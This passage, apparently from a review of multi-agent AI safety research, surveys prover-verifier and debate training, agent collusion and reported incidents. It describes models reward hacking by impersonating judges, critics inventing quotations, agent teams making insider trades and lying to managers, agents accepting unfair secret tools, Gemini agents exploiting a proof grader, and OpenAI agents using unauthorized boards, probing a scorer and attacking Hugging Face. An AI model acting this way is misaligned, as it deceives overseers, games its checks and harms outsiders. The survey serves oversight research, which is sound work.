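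In the ideal equilibrium, the verifier commits first, accepts every helpful solution and rejects every sneaky one. Kirchner and colleagues proved that such an equilibrium exists exactly when perfect checking is possible, but their proof allows provers that can produce any solution. Actual training moved verifiers toward this ideal without reaching it. The sneaky prover needed more steps to fool each successive verifier, and separately trained attackers also took longer. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

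The single-agent comparison, a prover rewarded only for correct answers, became the most accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. Human checkers, who had 45 seconds for each solution, became slower and less accurate at judging them. The helpful prover's solutions stayed about as easy to check as the original model's and were correct much more often, though less often than the single-agent prover's. Kirchner and colleagues call this accuracy gap between the two provers a legibility tax.

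In a pilot study with design flaws, people also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions as its training went on. This suggests that learning to fool a small model can help a prover fool people. As with Self-RedTeam, the finished model would have practised deception in one of its two roles.

Sharing one model between the roles may also have lowered accuracy, since the helpful prover got worse towards the end of each round. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reproduced this decline with different models. The paper's own method, which uses a separate model to solve the problem, did not show the decline. In the reproduction, the sneaky prover failed to catch up with the helpful one in the fourth round, after eight passes through the data.

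### Training language models to debate

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), debaters defended assigned answers to reading-comprehension questions. Training them to win raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training a single model to persuade the judge produced no such gain.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate training also improves the answers. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model acts as judge. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better.

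The Google DeepMind team trained a Gemini model on hard competition-style mathematics problems. The model wrote a solution as Alice and then a short critique of it as Bob. A weaker Gemini model, which was not updated during training, acted as judge and voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. Each role's reward was its share of the votes, so six votes for Alice gave Alice 0.75 and Bob 0.25. In the single-agent version, the judge saw only Alice's solution.

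Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 per cent with debate and 72.6 per cent without it. A model rewarded for matching the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent in its only run, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap.

The larger difference came after the peak. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or Bob, and by 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of her solutions contained them. With Bob, her accuracy held up and no such comments appeared. This matters because developers without the correct answers cannot tell when to stop training. However, the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of their training data improved Alice's solutions. Slower learning may explain some of the delay in reward hacking, though probably not the higher peak.

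Training Bob seems to have been necessary, because preliminary experiments with critics that did not learn showed no improvement. Kenton and colleagues also matched each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. Both players improved at first and then levelled off, with no clear sign of the cycles that Irving and colleagues had feared.

### Honest answers, dishonest critiques

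Alice did best by solving the problem, but Bob did not become honest. He was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did, but by the end he rarely conceded. He pointed out real gaps in Alice's reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge, he invented quotations and falsely said that Alice had misread the question.

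The payoffs explain this. Irving and colleagues' debaters may agree on an answer, but here Bob earns more only when the judge rejects Alice's. If her solution is correct, he can gain only by misleading the judge. Without a word limit, he won almost every debate because his long arguments swayed the judge. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also leave too little room to explain a subtle error fully. With the weakened judge, letting Alice reply made the verdicts more reliable, although she too resorted to capital letters and accusations.

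Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of a similar experiment on easier problems, in which accuracy rose but the critic's spurious objections increasingly misled the judge. Debate training can thus improve the answers users see while teaching the same model to deceive in another role.

Bob's difficulty in convincing the judge of the truth challenges the central claim about lying more directly. He learned to classify solutions well when the researchers rewarded him for doing so correctly, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for leading the judge to the right verdict. Recognizing a lie was therefore easier than getting a weak judge to accept the refutation.

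A better judge might change this. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the result in its title, so experiments with weak AI judges may understate how well debate would work with people. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that untrained debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

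### Could the two sides collude?

Debate relies on copies of one model opposing each other, but those copies can have reasons to cooperate. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge.

Two copies of a model could both defend the same false answer in a debate, but their opposed payoffs discourage this. Suppose each copy wins half the time when both defend the false answer. If a copy that exposed the lie would win every time, ordinary reinforcement learning should reinforce exposing it. Piche and colleagues' models became greedy towards their own copies for the same reason, and in a debate that greed would help the trainer.

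But two honest copies would also win half the time each, so a model that wanted the false answer accepted for some reason outside the game could collude without losing reward. If each copy expected the other to act as it did, neither would expect to gain by exposing the lie. Training could end the collusion only if one of them sometimes tried to expose the lie anyway.

Changing the payoffs could make collusion more attractive. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but warned that the debaters could then earn the reward by telling consistent lies. They also suggested letting each debater read the other's internal activity, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover. This would help an honest debater against a liar, but it could also help two liars coordinate.

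Kenton and colleagues came closest to testing collusion when they instructed Alice to give wrong answers and Bob to lead the weakened judge to the wrong verdict. Training overrode Alice's instruction, and her peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debates. But Bob kept inventing errors, which made the judge less reliable. The result is encouraging about collusion that starts with a prompt, though the researchers call this a relatively mild test. A model that learned to collude during earlier training might be much harder to correct, especially if it recognized the debate as training and avoided moves that would expose its partner.

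## Groups of language-model agents compared with single agents

Debaters have opposed payoffs, which gives each a reason to expose the other. Agents on the same team have no such reason, and a team may do things that its members would not do alone. Most studies of this possibility group existing models without training them together, so they show how agents behave in a group but not what they would learn from training in one.

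### Insider trading, alone and in a team

*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in a simulated investment firm. Public advice is to hold a stock, but a private tip reveals that a merger is imminent. If the agent trades on the tip, it must explain the trade to a manager, who asks directly whether it knew about the merger beforehand.

In the single-agent version, one agent does everything. In the team version, Maya passes on market information, Noah recommends a strategy, and Elena decides whether to trade and writes the report. No prompt tells the agents to use the tip or hide it. The researchers tested seven open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They varied the instructions, from ethical to ruthless, and the pressures on the agents, such as an existential threat or a high risk of detection. Another language model judged the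 results, which are shown here as percentages.

| Measure | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an insider trade | 35.4 | 68.2 |
| Insider trades followed by a deceptive report | 90.8 | 91.4 |
| Deceptive reports maintained under questioning | 96.5 | 99.8 |
| All runs that ended in sustained deception | 31.0 | 62.2 |

The last row is the product of the other three. Teams made the forbidden trade nearly twice as often as single agents, but were hardly more likely to lie afterwards. If teams had lied only as often after a trade as single agents did, about 60 per cent of their runs would still have ended in sustained deception. Working in a team therefore increased deception mainly by making agents more likely to break the rule.

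The gap between teams and single agents was largest when ethical instructions conflicted with an existential threat. Teams sustained a deception in 80 per cent of those runs, 71 percentage points more than single agents. With ruthless instructions, the gap was 19 points.

Onyame and colleagues cite shared cover stories as evidence that the group itself was deceiving strategically. The division of labour could explain much of the increase more simply. Passing on private information is part of Maya's job, so Elena receives the tip in a routine briefing, along with a colleague's recommendation. A single agent has to decide for itself that the tip is usable. Having one agent play all three roles in turn would help separate the two explanations. Free discussion does not seem necessary for sustained deception. In a test of the smallest Llama model under existential threat, teams that passed work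 along in a fixed order sustained deception in 85 per cent of runs, compared with 78 per cent for teams that discussed the decision freely.

### Training individuals to be honest

The researchers then trained the models on examples of honesty that did not involve insider trading, such as disclosing a harmful instruction or admitting an earlier lie. Sustained deception fell from 31 to 16 per cent of runs for single agents and from 62 to 30 per cent for teams, mostly because the agents traded on the tip less often. Teams did so in 37 per cent of runs, down from 68, but about 86 per cent of those trades still led to a deceptive report.

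A second stage of training, called PACT, uses a small honest model to teach a larger one:

1. The researchers train the small model on the honesty examples and then freeze it.
2. The larger model, which has already had the first stage of training, writes its own answers to other prompts from the same collection.
3. At each point in an answer, both models give probabilities for the next word. Training moves the larger model's probabilities towards the small model's.

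The quantity that training reduces is

D = Σᵥ π(v) log [π(v) / w(v)]

Here π(v) is the larger model's probability for word *v*, and w(v) is the small model's. Suppose the next word will begin either a denial or an admission. If the larger model gives the denial 90 per cent and the small model gives it 10 per cent, D is about 1.76. If the larger model moves to 50 per cent, D falls to about 0.51, and it reaches zero when the two models agree. Because the larger model writes the answers, it gets this correction in the situations that its own words lead to.

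After PACT, sustained deception fell to 6 per cent for single agents and 15 per cent for teams. PACT followed the first stage, so extra training alone may explain some of the improvement. But when the smallest Llama model worked in a fixed order with a high risk of detection, insider trades rose from 15 per cent after the first stage to 20 per cent after PACT.

Training models individually can therefore make a group of them more honest. But the trained teams were still two and a half times as likely as the trained single agents to sustain a deception, so a developer who tested only single agents would underestimate the risk from teams.

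### Shared goals and silence

Agents that share a goal can still deceive one another. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues placed GPT-5.4 agents in a simulation where they gathered resources and could talk freely. The prompts did not mention deception or strategy. Agents whose goals agreed with one another's, which the researchers call "aligned", deceived in 28.65 per cent of their messages, compared with 21.65 per cent for competing agents and 19.31 per cent in groups with mixed goals.

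Competing agents stopped talking and hoarded resources, so the gap in deception between them and agents with shared goals was much larger when the researchers counted deceptions per opportunity instead of per message. About one in five deceptive rounds was premeditated in groups with shared goals, compared with about four in five among competitors, where planning mostly meant withholding information. Depending on the group, 61 to 93 per cent of premeditated rounds contained no deceptive message. Counting false messages therefore makes competitors look more honest than they are, as it did with He and colleagues' model.

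The figure for agents with shared goals should also be read with caution, because an unplanned false statement may be a mistake or a promise that the agent later failed to keep, and neither is deception under Ward and colleagues' definition. Fabrication became two to seven times as common in later rounds, as the settlement's resources ran down, which suggests that scarcity mattered as well as goals. The study has no lone agent as a baseline, so it doesn't show whether being in a group increased deception.

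### Cooperation at customers' expense

The clearest harm from cooperation falls on people outside the group. Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them $5, and each chooses a price of $8 or $10. A hundred customers buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices match.

| | Second shop charges $10 | Second shop charges $8 |
|---|---|---|
| **First shop charges $10** | $250, $250 | $0, $300 |
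| **First shop charges $8** | $300, $0 | $150, $150 |

The shops face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means charging $10. If they meet repeatedly, grim trigger keeps both prices at $10 as long as the chance of another round is at least one third. Each shop then earns $100 more per round than if both charged $8, and customers pay the extra $200. An algorithm trained alone against a shop with a fixed price would learn to charge $8 whatever that price was. The high price depends on each shop expecting the other to react to a price cut.

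Algorithms can learn such arrangements by themselves. In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues trained Q-learning pricing algorithms against one another in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the others punished it with a temporary price war and then gradually returned to high prices. This joint training produced cooperation that harmed outsiders. In 2024, Sara Fish and colleagues found that language models asked to set prices also reached high prices, with no joint training, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices were.

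Agents will also accept an explicit offer to collude. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents in four-player games either a private channel to one partner or secret strategic hints for the pair. The offer stated that the tool was unfair to the other players, and the agent could refuse without penalty. The games were a bluffing card game and a version of the apple-harvesting game in which somebody must clean the river.

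Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98 per cent of the time. Removing the instruction to maximize points had little effect on most of them, though GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100 to 14 per cent. Pairs of smaller models that used the tools coordinated against the other two players and gained a lasting lead.

The two models that refused, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, often accepted when the offer did not mention the unfairness. Claude then took the private channel every time and the hints about half the time. Zeng and Rudzicz conclude that refusing an unfair offer does not mean refusing the capability itself. Their conclusion is right but limited, because an agent that accepts the neutral offer may not have worked out who would lose. The ten models that accepted after reading the warning are stronger evidence of indifference to outsiders.

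Refusals also protected the other players, which the acceptance rates do not show. GPT-4.1 accepted the hints every time but chose Claude as its partner in 97 per cent of cases. Claude refused, so only 3 per cent of GPT-4.1's attempted alliances formed. This protection lasts only while conspirators keep choosing an agent that refuses, and agents that learned from these failures would presumably choose someone else.

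### Cheating and reporting among 100 agents

ozb hoped that agents living together would catch and punish cheats. A Google DeepMind experiment became an accidental test of this. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, describes how the researchers gave 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They wanted to see how the agents would collaborate. The agents could use a public board and direct messages, and every submission that passed the grader went automatically into a shared library. Their instructions forbade cheating, but nothing except the grader enforced the ban.

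In the first hour, the agents solved 37 of the problems honestly. Then a stuck agent found a gap in the grader's checks that let it change what a conjecture meant, making the proof trivial. Other agents found the trick in the library, and within 27 minutes the group had finished the remaining problems. About 14 per cent of the agents cheated. Around a quarter began checking others' work, boycotting or filing complaints.

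The complaints show that agents may object to one another's cheating without being asked. But at least about 60 of the 100 agents neither cheated nor objected. The objectors also had little power, because a cheat kept its credit unless the grader changed, whereas agents in ozb's society can deny a cheat food. An experiment in which a complaint could cancel a result would test policing better, though it would also give agents a reason to make false accusations.

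All 100 agents ran on the same model, so the cheats, objectors and bystanders differed only in their assigned personas, their luck and what they had seen. An agent that reported cheating might have cheated in another agent's position, so releasing only the agents that reported it would not give developers a more honest model.

A single discovery matters much more when agents share their work. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1 per cent chance of finding the flaw on its own. If they work in isolation, about one will cheat. If they share a library, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one finds the flaw, and any of the others can then copy its method. The experiment had no isolated agents for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the cheating was due to the group.

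### One persuasive agent in a team

A single agent can also spread cooperation. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had two teams of five play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Before each round, teammates argued in turn and then voted on their team's move. The researchers had a larger model write arguments for cooperating, and trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate those arguments.

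Teams with no trained agent cooperated in 24.8 per cent of rounds. Teams with one trained agent and four untrained ones cooperated in 62.2 per cent, and teams with five trained agents in 95.6 per cent. When the lone trained agent could announce its vote but not argue for it, cooperation fell to 38 per cent, so most of its influence came from its arguments. Some of the gain may have another cause, because one agent trained on unrelated reasoning problems raised cooperation to 41 per cent. But adding more such agents did not help, so that increase may be partly due to chance.

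The same method can also spread defection. Placing one agent trained to argue for defecting among untrained Llama agents reduced cooperation from 62 to 13 per cent. Hsing and colleagues call the effect "alignment propagation", but the untrained agents were easy to persuade in either direction.

One test used Sugarscape, a simulated world where 100 agents must trade sugar and spice in pairs to survive. All the agents had instructions to exploit others. When all 100 were trained, 91.5 per cent of encounters ended in a completed trade, compared with 21.6 per cent when none were. This shows that the training carried over to a new game, but it does not show that a few trained agents can change how a large group behaves.

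A separate test mixed trained agents with untrained ones that had neutral instructions. The table shows how often two untrained agents completed a trade.

| Share of trained agents | Successful trades between untrained agents |
|---|---|
| None | 34.8 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 34.5 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 30.2 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 38.2 per cent |

The trained agents traded well with everyone, but had little effect on how the others treated one another until half the population was trained. A speaker in a team discussion reaches everybody at once, but in private trades an untrained agent may have several bad encounters and become pessimistic before it meets a trained one.

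The training examples could also teach agents to keep cooperating with opponents who exploit them. Hsing and colleagues kept only examples in which the agent cooperated whatever its opponents did, and removed any reasoning about retaliation. Because some rounds count for more than others, the whole game is worth 25 ordinary rounds. Against opponents who always defect, a team that always cooperated would lose 6 points per ordinary round, or 150 over the game, but would lose only 75 if it defected too. Piche and colleagues' agents were also open to exploitation after training on the sum of both players' payoffs.

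### Agents that gave up their own tasks

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were each supposed to work alone on a separate task in ExploitGym, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws. Instead, they found a way to communicate through an unauthorized message board and used it to help one another cheat. Of these agents, 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes what the evaluator METR and the safety organization Redwood Research learned from the agents' records.

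The agents wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. To find out how the scorer worked, they recruited "sacrificial" agents, which ended their own runs so that the rest could learn from the result. Redwood Research reports that the group reached milestones its members could not have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments.

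*Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes an earlier group of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki in June. They were only supposed to look things up on the web, but they used the wiki to pool answers and share ways around their restrictions.

In a September 2026 essay, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio traces these behaviours to two stages of training. Models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals. Reinforcement learning then makes them act as if they were seeking reward, even after training has ended. Such agents have a reason to communicate and work together whenever their goals overlap. Bengio expects these behaviours to become more severe as models improve, unless developers change the principles they use to train models.

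This explains the sharing well. One agent's success in ExploitGym did not reduce another's, so an agent lost little by helping, whereas Piche and colleagues' greedy models could gain in ways that left each other worse off. The sacrifices are harder to explain, because an agent that seeks reward for its own task gains nothing by ending that task.

i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports three hypotheses from Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University. Training to be agreeable may make agents give in to pressure. In one case, an agent doubted that the sacrifice was worthwhile until others had urged it repeatedly. Agents may also be imitating the many human stories of solidarity and self-sacrifice, or they may have learned from multi-agent training that rewarded a shared result. Rubin stresses that these are only hypotheses and warns against assuming that the agents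 feel real solidarity.

A less dramatic explanation is that some agents thought they had little to lose by ending the run. Those that had seen an answer obtained by cheating regarded themselves as "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to disqualify them. Investigators could test this explanation by comparing how often poisoned agents and others volunteered. The reasoning about copies described by the Google team could also lead an agent to make a sacrifice, if it expected similar agents to do the same for it. However, none of these accounts reports evidence that the agents reasoned this way.

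Bengio describes the agents in such incidents as trying to evade detection, but according to Greenblatt's summary, they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and mostly wanted to fool the scorer. This difference matters for judging the agents' intentions but less for oversight, because fooling a scorer that determines the reward amounts to fooling the trainer.

Rubin's third hypothesis bears most directly on joint training. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May. If so, training meant for separate agents had accidentally become multi-agent training. An agent that found a useful answer on a board would earn more reward, so training would strengthen the habit of looking there. It would not directly encourage posting, and it would discourage sacrifice, because neither helps the agent's own score. The independent investigation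 covered only one week in July, so it could not establish what the agents had learned in earlier training.
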